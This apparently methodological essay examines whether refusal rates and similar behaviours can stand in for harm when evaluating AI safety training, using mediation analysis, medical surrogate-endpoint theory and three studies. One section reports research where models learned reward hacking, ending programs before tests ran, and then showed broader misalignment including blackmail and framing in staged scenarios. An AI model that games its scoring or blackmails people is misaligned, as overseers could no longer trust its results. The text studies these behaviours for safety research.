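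E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.30 × (0.40 + δ) = 0.190 + 0.30δ,

and the direct effect, in points, is −4.0 + 30δ. It reaches zero when δ is 0.133, and beyond that the treated answers do more harm than the untreated ones.

To judge whether such a value is plausible, it helps to think of a specific hidden feature, such as technical detail in the request. If the feature raises the harm of an answer by g, and is more common among the refused requests by a share d, then δ = g × d. The direct effect is then:

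| Extra harm from the feature (g) | 20 points more common (d = 0.2) | 40 points more common (d = 0.4) | 60 points more common (d = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −3.4 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| 0.30 | −2.2 | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| 0.50 | −1.0 | +2.0 | +5.0 |

A hidden feature of moderate strength would be enough to remove or reverse the direct effect. The indirect effect is more secure. Randomising the treatment fixes the total effect at −14.5 points, so the hidden feature can only shift points between the direct and indirect effects, and in this table the indirect effect stays well below zero, ranging from −11.1 to −19.5 points.

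This is why an adjustment for a randomised comparison should not change the total effect. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* uses a simpler rule. It multiplies a confounder's strength by a correlation, then subtracts the product from the total effect and half the product from the indirect effect. The paper then reports the share of scenarios in which its conclusions hold. The half is arbitrary, and the share depends on which scenarios the analyst includes.

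Paired records can supply a realistic value for δ. In the altered example above, the untreated answers average 0.55 in harm on requests the treated version refuses and 0.35 on those it answers. If the treated answers would show the same gap, δ is 0.20, the direct effect is +2.0 points and the indirect effect is −16.5 points.

When pairing isn't possible, the analyst can omit a measured confounder and see how far the estimates move. Omitting the user's message in the two-turn example moved both effects by 4.7 points, and a hidden variable of similar strength could plausibly do the same. If it pushed in the opposite direction, it would nearly cancel the indirect effect of −4.9. Longer conversations need a value of δ for each turn, and errors at early turns can affect everything that follows, so it is sensible to vary these values together as well as one at a time.

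## Three published studies judged by these standards

Of the three studies, only the one on teams of AI agents contains an explicit mediation analysis. The other two, on reward hacking and on OpenAI's safe-completion training, each measure both a behaviour that could serve as a proxy and an outcome closer to harm.

### Teams of agents building a medical classifier

*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents achieved business goals better than a single agent but behaved less safely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

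In the main task, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set have sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% and discharging the rest costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the program catches.

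The basic team had a project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one module. Other teams added a group chat, a safety document written by the manager, a "safety lead" (a coder with authority over the safety of the whole system), or both the document and the lead. The analysis covers 1,054 attempts by five Anthropic models, with configurations assigned at random. The unit is one attempt, which suits a claim about how to organise these models.

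An AI annotator read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the complete program on real data (T), discovered that it was harming patients (D) and tried to fix it (F). Srinivasan and colleagues suspected that agents in teams do these things less often because each assumes that safety is someone else's job.

#### The difference-in-coefficients method

To test this, they fitted two regressions of the safety score Y:

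Y = model + τ(configuration) + error

Y = model + τ′(configuration) + β_T T + β_D D + β_F F + error

Here τ is a configuration's gain over the basic team, and τ′ is the gain that remains once the regression includes the three behaviours. The method takes τ − τ′ as the indirect effect. *A Tutorial on Conducting Mediation Analysis with Exposure Mixtures* (2025) explains that, in linear models without interactions, this difference equals the configuration's effect on each behaviour multiplied by that behaviour's β, summed over the three behaviours.

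| Configuration | Gain over the basic team | With T | With T and D | With T, D and F | Share "mediated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.168 | 0.039 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.099 | 0.032 | 74% |
| Team with safety lead | 0.264 | 0.197 | 0.182 | 0.064 | 76% |
| Team with safety document | 0.152 | 0.153 | 0.154 | 0.144 | 6% |
| Team with both | 0.318 | 0.255 | 0.242 | 0.120 | 62% |

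The single agent's advantage nearly disappears, while the safety document's gain barely changes. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document instead works by making agents more cautious within their own modules.

These shares measure natural indirect effects through the three behaviours together only if nothing unrecorded affects both the behaviours and the score, and if each behaviour has the same effect on the score in every configuration. Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004) showed in *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* that the method can fail even without confounding if the treatment and the mediator interact. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* reports simulations in which the bias in the direct effect grew as the interaction got stronger.

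Interaction is plausible here because a single agent can rewrite the whole program, while a coder may change only one module. Suppose agents attempt a fix in 20% of team attempts and 70% of single-agent attempts. Without a fix, both configurations score 0.40. A fix adds 0.10 for a team and 0.50 for a single agent, so the team averages 0.42 and the single agent 0.75, a gap of 0.33. Fixing accounts for 76% or 15% of that gap, depending on the order of decomposition. With equal numbers of attempts, the regression would estimate one effect of 0.327 per fix for both configurations and attribute 0.5 × 0.327 = 0.16 to fixing, or 50% of the gap. A reader given only the 50% could not tell how far apart the other two percentages are.

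#### Behaviours that nobody assigned

Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that random assignment makes the configurations' total effects causal but not the mediated shares, because they observed the behaviours rather than assigning them. At least two hidden variables could bias those shares. One is how strongly the agents in a given attempt favoured patients over cost. Agents that favour patients more will presumably both attempt more fixes and choose a program that treats more people, so the analysis would attribute too much of the effect to fixing.

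The other is the quality of the first working version, which depends on the configuration and is therefore a treatment-induced confounder. Agents can discover harm only if the program causes it. This may be why the coefficient for discovery is negative in the full regression (−0.176), while those for testing (+0.096) and fixing (+0.358) are positive. Poor first versions lead to more fixes and lower final scores, which would make fixing look less useful than it is. The two biases push in opposite directions, and the data don't show which is larger.

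Of the 0.202 drop in the single agent's advantage, testing accounts for 0.057, discovery for 0.016 and fixing for 0.129. These figures would change if the variables entered the analysis in another order, but the total would not, so the claim about all three behaviours together is safer than a claim about any one. Agents can also test, fix and test again, but a yes-or-no label for the whole attempt records only whether each behaviour happened at some point, so an early fix counts the same as a failed fix at the end.

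#### An annotator that knows the result

Before reading the transcripts, the annotator learned the attempt's final sensitivity, average cost and rate of missed sepsis. This could let the outcome influence the measurement of the mediator, because an annotator who knows that the program worked well may be more likely to see a successful correction in an ambiguous transcript. To guard against this, the annotator was instructed not to reason backwards from the result, to support every positive label with a verbatim quotation and to treat ambiguous cases as negative.

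A small calculation illustrates how much an annotator's knowledge of the result could inflate the share attributed to fixing. Suppose fixes have no effect, and good results occur in 40% of team attempts and 80% of single-agent attempts. A random 30% of transcripts are ambiguous, and in these the annotator records a fix whenever the result was good. Half of the remaining transcripts contain a clear fix, under both configurations. The regression would then attribute 7% of the single agent's advantage to fixing. If 60% of transcripts were ambiguous, it would attribute 31%. This bias alone would therefore probably not produce a share of 84%.

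The safety document also raised scores, so if knowing the results had biased the annotator toward seeing success in the transcripts, its mediated share should be sizeable too. The estimate is only 6%, which further suggests that this bias was not at work, but the interval for the indirect effect runs from −0.060 to +0.069, which allows a share of up to 45%. Annotating a sample again with the results hidden would take little work and be more convincing.

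#### Shares outside the normal range

The pooled 84% also conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Single agent's gain | With T, D and F | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 0.595 | 0.122 | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.357 | 0.156 | 56% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.348 | −0.064 | 118% |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.047 | 0.008 | 84% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.009 | −0.123 | undefined |

A share above 100% means the remaining effect has the opposite sign. For Sonnet 4.6, the calculation gives an indirect effect of +0.132 and a direct effect of −0.123, which nearly cancel. The group chat has a share of −270% on Opus 4.6 because it lowered the score by only 0.028, which the regression splits into +0.076 through the three behaviours and −0.104 by other routes. *LiMA*, a paper on mediation in genetics, also recommends looking at the two effects separately in such cases.

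Each of these cells contains only 24 to 49 attempts, so some of the variation is noise. Still, the table supports a large role for the three behaviours only in the three models with a substantial gap. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 had little gap for the behaviours to explain.

#### The recommender task

The mediation result was much weaker on a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of them misinformation. The single agent's advantage fell only from 0.124 to 0.104, so the mediated share was 16%. None of the five indirect effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The safety lead's mediated share was 111%, but its gain was only 0.015.

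Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the result to small effects rather than a lack of data, since the intervals are three to five times narrower than on the sepsis task. Agents in the basic team discovered harm in about 7% of attempts, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. Fixing may also have been less effective. On the sepsis task, 31% of attempts scored a perfect 1, which a program can achieve by treating nearly everyone, whereas a recommender that returns a full list of 50 can score at most 0.90.

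The study's best evidence against doubts about the sepsis result is an experiment that made one coder, the safety lead, responsible for the whole system. This restored single-agent patterns of testing and fixing and raised the score by 0.264, slightly more than the single agent's advantage. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for that task, although a lead may also change the program in ways the three labels don't capture. A sharper test would randomise the behaviours more directly. The study already includes prompts that give agents the exact command for testing the whole program, but the mediation analysis leaves out those configurations.

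The result for the safety document may be the most useful one for anyone choosing a proxy. A developer who scored teams on how often they test and fix would have dismissed the document, even though it raised the safety score by 15 points.

### Beliefs about reward hacking

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, for instance by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this in training can become misaligned more broadly, deceiving users or helping with misuse. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this broader misalignment by first teaching a model that reward hacking is acceptable, hoping it would then not associate hacking with other bad behavior.

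The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find weaknesses. The model then went through 24 steps of reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, where cheating was rewarded. Other runs skipped the documents, and some of these used an "inoculation prompt" during training, a statement that hacking was acceptable in this case. The misalignment score averages ten measures, eight from an automated auditor and two from staged scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

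The proxy is a set of eleven tests of whether the model had adopted the intended belief. Most come from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which studied how deeply models hold implanted facts. The tests included direct questions, related tasks, attempts to argue the model out of the belief and requests that it judge its own hacks. The documents moved the results of all eleven tests in the intended direction.

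Misalignment moved the wrong way. Among runs that learned to hack, those with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and those without documents or inoculation prompts scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Part of the gap came before any reinforcement learning. The documents raised the blackmail measure from about 0 to 0.9, which adds 0.09 to an average of ten. Jose and Stastny therefore repeated the comparison without it:

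| Average misalignment, without the blackmail measure | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The documents' effect after training is 0.432 − 0.298 = 0.134, of which 0.033 was present before training. The other 0.101, about three-quarters, appeared during reinforcement learning.

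These results show that judging this intervention by its belief scores led to the wrong conclusion, but they don't show how the belief itself affected misalignment. It may have had no effect, or it may have reduced misalignment while something else in the documents increased it by more. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between hacking and misalignment. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would need models that had read similar documents but held the belief to different degrees.

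#### Hack rate as a repeated mediator

The hack rate is easier to analyse because Jose and Stastny measured it throughout training. Misalignment rose as hacking began, both with and without the documents. As with refusals and unsafe responses across epochs, the two could have risen together because both depend on the same changing weights. In an experimental comparison on patched problems, where hacking was impossible, the document-trained model's misalignment reached only 0.334 instead of 0.432. Patching keeps the hack rate at zero for the entire run, and developers lack that degree of control over refusals. However, the model also learns something different in place of hacking.

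By the last checkpoint, hack rates were close to 100% with and without the documents. If the mediator is the final hack rate, then M(1) = M(0) for these runs, the natural indirect effect is zero, and the whole difference in misalignment is direct. This follows without assumptions about confounders or cross-world independence, because the documents didn't change the mediator.

The history of hacking did differ. Nearly every run with the documents was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, earlier than runs without them, so the runs with documents might have had more practice. Jose and Stastny have a good reply, based on their training method, GRPO. It generates a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once every answer in the group is a successful hack, the scores are equal and the model almost stops changing. Each run therefore gets roughly the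 amount of training in hacking that the transition to hacking provides, whenever that transition occurs. In the runs with documents, misalignment also stayed flat after the hack rate levelled off.

Restricting the comparison to runs that learned to hack selects on the mediator. The documents made models more likely to learn to hack, and runs that never hacked showed no rise in misalignment, so leaving those runs out probably understates the documents' total harm.

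Inoculation prompts had the opposite effect from the documents. Models trained with them still hacked, but their level of misalignment was close to that of models that never learned to hack. The prompts didn't lower the final hack rate, so their benefit must also be direct with respect to that rate. A developer who scored interventions on hack rate would have seen no benefit. According to Jose and Stastny, the UK AI Security Institute's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models it tested, so the result may not hold everywhere. Models with equal hack rates may also have behaved differently, since the problems allowed two kinds of hack and the mix could vary.

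#### What a p-value of 0.008 means with nine runs

Jose and Stastny treated the training run as the unit and compared four runs that used the documents with five that didn't. They used a permutation test, which asks how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if the labels "documents" and "no documents" were arbitrary. The number of ways to choose which four of nine runs get the first label is

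9! / (4! × 5!) = 126.

If the documents made no difference, each of the 126 ways to label four of the nine runs as having documents would be equally likely. The four runs with documents had the four highest scores, so no other labelling gives a larger difference in that direction. The p-value is therefore 1/126 = 0.0079, which rounds to 0.008 and is the smallest this test can give with groups of five and four runs.

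A two-sided test also counts equally large differences in the opposite direction. With groups of equal size, swapping the two labels always produces one, so the smallest possible p-value for four runs against four is 2/70, or 0.029. With unequal groups, giving the "documents" label to the four lowest runs may not produce as large a difference, and here it evidently didn't. Without the blackmail measure, the p-values were 0.016 (2 of 126 labellings) against ordinary hackers and 0.024 (3 of 126) against inoculated ones.

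A p-value at this floor shows that the groups didn't overlap, but not how far apart they were. It would have been the same if the runs with documents had all scored 0.9. The floor also limits how many comparisons a study of this size can support. A standard Bonferroni correction for seven comparisons requires a p-value below 0.05/7 = 0.0071, which nine runs can't reach.

The test also has a narrow scope, because all four runs with documents appear to have started from the same document-trained model. They show how much the results of reinforcement learning vary from that starting point, but not how much they would vary if someone repeated the document training. A claim about such documents in general would therefore rest on one treated unit. Jose and Stastny limit their conclusions to the scale and documents they tested, and point out that they used one base model and one training environment.

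In another of the paper's experiments, the implanted belief affected later training as intended. The model was first trained on about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, an association the original model lacked. After it learned to hack through reinforcement learning, it gave more consequentialist answers. The original model didn't, despite the same reinforcement learning. Implanted beliefs can therefore influence later training, but their scores on belief tests didn't distinguish the case where this went as intended from the one where it went wrong.

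### Safe-completions and the missing refusal rate

OpenAI's comparison of refusal training with safe-completion training is more relevant to whether refusals mediate safety gains. Yuan and colleagues compared a matched pair of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four responses per prompt from each model. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

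Safe-completion training teaches a model to choose between answering directly, giving a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and refusing while explaining why and suggesting alternatives. An AI grader classified each prompt as benign, dual-use (unclear intent) or malicious.

| Intent | Safety, matched pair | Severity of unsafe responses, matched pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
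|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Shift from moderate towards low or negligible | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher with safe-completions | Shift from moderate towards low or negligible | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar, with a small decline for illicit topics | Fewer of high severity, more of low severity | 10 points higher |

The severity results in the table cover only unsafe responses, which can mislead. Suppose one model gives 100 unsafe responses, 40 of them severe, and another gives the same 100 plus 60 mildly unsafe ones. The second model is worse, but its share of severe responses is 25% rather than 40%. Yuan and colleagues address this in an appendix by using all responses as the denominator, and severity still shifts downwards.

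#### Could the gain run through refusals?

The paper doesn't report how often each model refused, so nobody can calculate the indirect effect from its results. The other evidence is mixed. On malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale on which a flat refusal scores 1, so flat refusals must have become less common or more informative. In a summary for OpenAI's website, Yuan and colleagues write that the training makes models more conservative "even when they do comply", which would be a direct effect. But in their leading example, a request for the electrical details of igniting fireworks, the older o3 answered in full, while GPT-5 declined to give the details and offered general advice. If that response counts as a refusal, the improvement in this example was an indirect effect.

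The answer therefore depends on the definition of a refusal. Suppose the refusal-trained model flatly refuses 20% of dual-use prompts and answers the rest with an average harm of 0.30. The safe-completion model flatly refuses 5%, refuses another 35% with alternatives and answers 60% with an average harm of 0.15. Refusals of both kinds do no harm, and the prompts are otherwise alike. Average harm across all prompts then falls from 0.24 to 0.09.

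| What counts as a refusal | Change in refusal rate | Direct effect, in points | Indirect effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusals only | 20% to 5% | −16.4 | +1.4 |
| Refusals with alternatives as well | 20% to 40% | −12.0 | −3.0 |

Depending on the analysis, the same responses would show either that refusals slightly increased harm or that they reduced it. In both analyses, most of the gain comes from milder answers, but that result follows from the made-up numbers.

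OpenAI could settle the matter without another training run. The matched pair of models produced about 72,000 responses to the same prompts, and each prompt was a fresh test for both models. Someone would need to label the refusals, separating flat ones from those that offer alternatives, and grade harm independently. The analyst could then see which prompts each model refuses and estimate parts of the hybrid systems by replacing answers with refusals.

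That would explain the difference between these two models, but the general claim that safe-completion training is better is based on one matched pair, with one training run per method. Human reviewers rated the safe-completion model's responses safe only three points more often. In the much smaller models of López-Ávila and colleagues, changing the seed alone could change the rate of unsafe responses by almost as much, and the reported standard errors don't include this variation between runs. The released models show the same pattern more strongly, which is encouraging, but they differ in many other ways that could contribute to it.

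#### Scoring helpfulness only on safe outputs

Yuan and colleagues averaged helpfulness over safe responses only, so that a model would get no credit for helping with something dangerous. This is a sensible way to describe one model, but it can bias a comparison between two models because the training changes which responses are safe.

Suppose a refusal-trained model refuses 50 of 100 prompts, scoring 1 for helpfulness on each, and fully answers the other 50, scoring 4. Twenty of those answers are unsafe. Average helpfulness over the 80 safe responses is (50 × 1 + 30 × 4)/80 = 2.13. New training changes only the 20 unsafe answers, making them vague enough to be safe and lowering their helpfulness scores to 3. Average helpfulness over the 100 safe responses is now (50 × 1 + 30 × 4 + 20 × 3)/100 = 2.30. The average has risen even though no response became more helpful and 20 became less helpful.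 If the training had turned those 20 answers into refusals instead, the average would have fallen to 1.90.

Comparing helpfulness only on prompts where both models respond safely removes this problem. In the example, that leaves the same 80 prompts and shows no change in helpfulness. The result applies only to prompts of that kind, but Yuan and colleagues already have the paired responses needed for the comparison.

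Selection bias is probably too small to explain the largest gain, which was more than 1 point on malicious prompts. If 87% of one model's responses and 90% of the other's were safe, as in the human evaluation, both models gave safe responses to at least 77% of prompts. Even if the remaining safe responses had the scores that would bias the comparison most, selection could create a difference of only about 0.43 points, though the safe shares for malicious prompts may differ from these overall figures. The small gains on benign and dual-use prompts are less certain.

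The human evaluation also avoids the problem, because reviewers compared the helpfulness of both models' responses to a prompt whether or not the responses were safe. They preferred the safe-completion model's response in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

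## Whether a mediated effect justifies scoring the next intervention on the proxy

One intervention can reduce harm by raising refusals even if other interventions that raise refusals do not reduce harm. A developer who has shown that an intervention worked through refusals will want to judge the next one on refusals alone, because refusals are easier to count than harm. But the developer's result compares two existing versions of a model, and judging the next intervention on refusals requires a prediction about a version that nobody has trained yet.

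In the single-measurement example, each extra refusal prevented 35 to 45 points of harm, because an answer would have been that much more harmful. The next intervention may add refusals on requests whose answers were never dangerous, which would prevent almost no harm. It may also make the remaining answers more harmful, which no analysis of the first intervention could reveal. If the developer starts training on the refusal rate, each refusal may also prevent less harm.

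Medical researchers are also tempted to score treatments on a proxy, because a trial that counts deaths can take many years and thousands of patients, while blood pressure responds in weeks. They call a measure that replaces the outcome a surrogate, and they have several competing standards for accepting one.

### Standards that use a single trial

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate by what a trial can conclude from it. A test for any effect of treatment on the surrogate must also be a valid test for any effect on the true outcome. To make this checkable, Prentice proposed the criterion

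λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t)),

where λ is the rate at which the outcome occurs at time t, x is the treatment, and S(t) is the surrogate's whole history up to then. Once we know the history, knowing the treatment must not improve the prediction. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and the treatment must not change it in ways that exactly cancel out.

Prentice's criterion suits refusals over many turns because S(t) is a history. In the two-turn example, refusal labels alone do not meet the criterion. After a refusal followed by an answer, average harm is 0.553 with the treated version and 0.393 with the untreated one. But Prentice allows the history to contain several variables, and adding the user's message removes this difference, because an answer to a given message does the same harm under both versions.

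Meeting the criterion doesn't prove that the surrogate carried the effect. In the example of weak and strong training runs, treated and untreated runs with a 70% refusal rate did equal harm, so the data would have met the criterion wherever a comparison was possible. But 69% of the effect was direct. Small studies may also lack the data to detect a violation. Baker, Izmirlian and Kipnis (2005), in *Resolving paradoxes involving surrogate end points*, caution that failing to reject the criterion doesn't validate a surrogate. Molenberghs et al. (2002) say that the criterion is equivalent to Prentice's definition only for yes-or-no outcomes.

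Prentice also stated that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. By the same reasoning, results from several kinds of refusal training would be weak evidence about safe-completion training, which works largely by changing the answers.

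Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed a less strict standard in 1992, the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains:

PE = 1 − β_S/β,

where β is the treatment's coefficient without adjustment for the surrogate and β_S is its coefficient with adjustment. The mediated shares in the study of agent teams came from this calculation. Besides producing the out-of-range percentages seen there, the method is very imprecise, as *A measure of the proportion of treatment effect explained* notes. Take a total effect of −3.0 points and an adjusted effect of −0.75, each with a standard error of 1.0 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two estimates. The total effect is clearly different from zero. The proportion explained is 75%, but its approximate 95% interval runs from 22% to 128%. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized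 Experiments*, discuss a rule based on the confidence limits of this proportion, and a lower limit of 22% would hardly persuade anyone.

#### Principal surrogacy

In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin instead grouped patients by the surrogate values each would have with and without treatment, then compared outcomes within the groups. One of their two requirements for a surrogate is causal necessity, which *Informed decision‐making* explains as meaning that the treatment can affect the outcome only in patients whose surrogate it changed. The other, according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, is that the surrogate predicts the outcome well in future use.

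These are the groups for the 100 requests in the single-measurement example, with the average change in harm within each:

| Untreated decision → treated decision | Requests | Change in harm, in points |
|---|---|---|
| refuses → refuses | 60 | 0 |
| answers → refuses | 30 | −45 |
| answers → answers | 10 | −10 |

The last row violates causal necessity because the treatment reduced harm without changing the decision. For graded surrogates, Gilbert and Hudgens use a "causal effect predictiveness surface" instead of such a table. It shows how well effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome. Gilbert and Hudgens have to predict each patient's missing surrogate value from a baseline characteristic because they lack the paired records that a developer can collect.

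Even a complete table describes only the treatment that produced it. The −45 is the harm of the answers that this training removed, so a recipe that trains the model to refuse thirty other requests needs a new table.

Joffe and Greene (2009), in *Related causal frameworks for surrogate outcomes*, divided methods for evaluating surrogates into two families. The first includes Prentice's criterion, the proportion explained, and direct and indirect effects. These methods are used to estimate how the treatment changes the surrogate and how the surrogate changes the outcome. The second includes principal surrogacy and comparisons across trials, which are used to look for an association between the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome, whatever the mechanism. A developer choosing a score for future interventions mostly needs this association, because the score has to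 predict their effects on the outcome.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can increase harm even if it raises refusals and refusals reduce harm. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this kind of failure the surrogate paradox; in this example, refusals are the surrogate for harm. They showed that the paradox can occur even when the surrogate meets several of the formal definitions then in use, including principal surrogacy.

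VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, traced the surrogate paradox to three possible causes. The treatment may harm the outcome through a path that bypasses the surrogate. An unmeasured common cause of the surrogate and the outcome may make the surrogate look more protective than it is. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in some units while the surrogate affects the outcome in different ones.

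The last of these is easy to overlook because it can arise without a direct effect or confounding in the study. For example, 100 harmful requests might include 80 mild and 20 severe ones. Under either version of the model, answering a mild request does 0.05 units of harm, answering a severe one does 0.90, and refusing does none.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mild requests refused, out of 80 | 40 | 72 |
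| Severe requests refused, out of 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Refusal rate | 58% | 84% |
| Average harm | 0.038 | 0.076 |

Refusals rise by 26 points, but harm doubles, increasing by 3.8 points, even though every refusal prevents some harm. The natural direct effect is zero, so a mediation analysis would correctly show that 100% of the treatment's effect on harm ran through refusals. Training could plausibly do this if it taught a model to refuse requests that sound alarming while making it more willing to help with technical ones.

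Researchers have since looked for conditions that exclude the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three, from work by Parast and colleagues. In terms of refusals, and using averages for simplicity, they are:

- within each version, refused requests lead to no more harm than answered ones
- the treatment doesn't lower the refusal rate
- among requests with the same decision, harm is no higher with the treatment than without it

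A short argument shows why these are enough. Let h_a(m) be average harm among requests that received decision m from version a. Then

Σ_m h₁(m) P(M(1) = m) ≤ Σ_m h₀(m) P(M(1) = m) ≤ Σ_m h₀(m) P(M(0) = m).

The left side is harm with the treatment and the right side is harm without it. The third condition gives the first inequality, and the other two give the second.

The example fails the third condition. Average harm among answered requests rises from 0.090 to 0.475 because more of the answered requests are now severe. Checking this condition requires harm data on the new intervention, and a developer who has those data can calculate the total effect directly, without a surrogate. Reporting refusals separately for mild and severe requests would have exposed this problem with much less effort.

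The paradox can also occur in individuals without showing up in the average. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues that bounds the share of people for whom a better surrogate value comes with a worse outcome.

### The arrhythmia trial

The standard medical warning concerns heart attack survivors, who are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent extra heartbeats. By the late 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The US regulator had approved the drugs because they did this, believing that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

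The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that belief. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes an initial phase in which 2,309 patients tried the drugs. The investigators then randomised only the 1,727 whose arrhythmia a drug had suppressed, so the surrogate had already improved in every randomised patient. They stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average follow-up of ten months.

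By the final count, summarised in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on those drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). According to the abstract of the final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, and other heart problems killed 17 and 5. The investigators could not explain the excess deaths, so we can't tell from the trial which of VanderWeele's causes was responsible. But the trial does show that a risk factor can respond to treatment in every patient while mortality more than doubles.

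Surrogate failures still occur, though they are usually less dramatic. In the United States, a cancer drug can receive accelerated approval for shrinking tumours, but its maker must later confirm that patients benefit. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) counts 31 cancer drugs for which the regulator has withdrawn such approvals, 25 of them since 2020, and reports that a growing number of confirmatory studies have failed to show the expected benefit. It recommends mediation analysis within subgroups of patients, since a surrogate may work for one group but not another.

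### Learning from many interventions

The most direct way to find out whether effects on refusals predict effects on harm is to measure both for many interventions. For each intervention j, let α_j be its effect on the refusal rate and β_j its effect on harm, both from a randomised comparison. The analyst then fits

β_j = γ₀ + γ₁α_j + ε_j

and uses the line to predict the effect on harm of a new intervention from its effect on refusals. An intercept γ₀ far from zero is a bad sign, because it means that interventions tend to change harm even when they leave refusals alone.

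*Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm* describes two measures of fit that Buyse and colleagues introduced. Trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β_j that α_j accounts for. Individual-level R² measures how strongly the surrogate and the outcome are associated in individual patients. Only trial-level R² is relevant to the next intervention. In the example with mild and severe requests, the individual-level association is clear because refused requests always do less harm, but the intervention increases harm.

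A good fit can still give imprecise predictions. In a hypothetical set of 12 past interventions, refusals rose by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points across interventions. The fitted line passes through the origin, each extra point of refusals goes with 0.4 points less harm, and the interventions scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 3 points. Trial-level R² is 0.66. For a new intervention that raises refusals by 10 points, the predicted effect on harm is −4.0 points, with a 95% prediction interval from −11.0 to +3.0. The interval would exclude an increase in harm only if the new intervention raised refusals by about 18 points or more. Statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect, and it is probably the most useful number for a developer who wants to know when a refusal score is enough.

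#### The data this would take

With five training runs per arm, 12 interventions need 120 runs. At the pessimistic estimate of run-to-run variation used earlier, the error in each estimated effect on harm would still be 2.5 points, nearly as large as the scatter in the example. Sharing one untreated arm among all the interventions would cut the number of runs by almost half. If that arm happened to refuse less and do more harm than usual, every intervention would look better on both measures by the same amounts. The slope wouldn't change, but the intercept could be wrong, and so could the predictions. With separate untreated arms, the chance error differs from one intervention to the next, which can create a false association between the two effects.

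Harm has to be measured separately from the proxy, and the past interventions have to resemble the next one. Twelve variants of refusal training are all similar, so a line fitted to their results can't be used to predict the effect of an intervention that changes how the model answers.

For very rare harms, the regression would have almost no outcome data. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model's harm rate is about 1.4 in 100,000 with the hypothesis that it is half that. If 100,000 test prompts produced no harmful responses, the odds in favor of the higher rate would only halve. Developers could validate refusals against common harms and assume that the result extends to catastrophic ones, but they would have no data to support that assumption.

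#### What related studies have found

No published study appears to have run this regression for safety training. The closest, by Williams and colleagues, compared pre-release tests with ChatGPT traffic and found that OpenAI's existing tests did little better than chance at predicting whether disallowed content would rise or fall. This is discouraging for using test scores as surrogates, but the study covers four deployments without random assignment, and its outcome was graded text.

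In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models to see whether one benchmark could replace another. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents and refusing to carry out harmful tasks (a rank correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value, so a line fitted through seven interventions could also show a trend that more data would remove.

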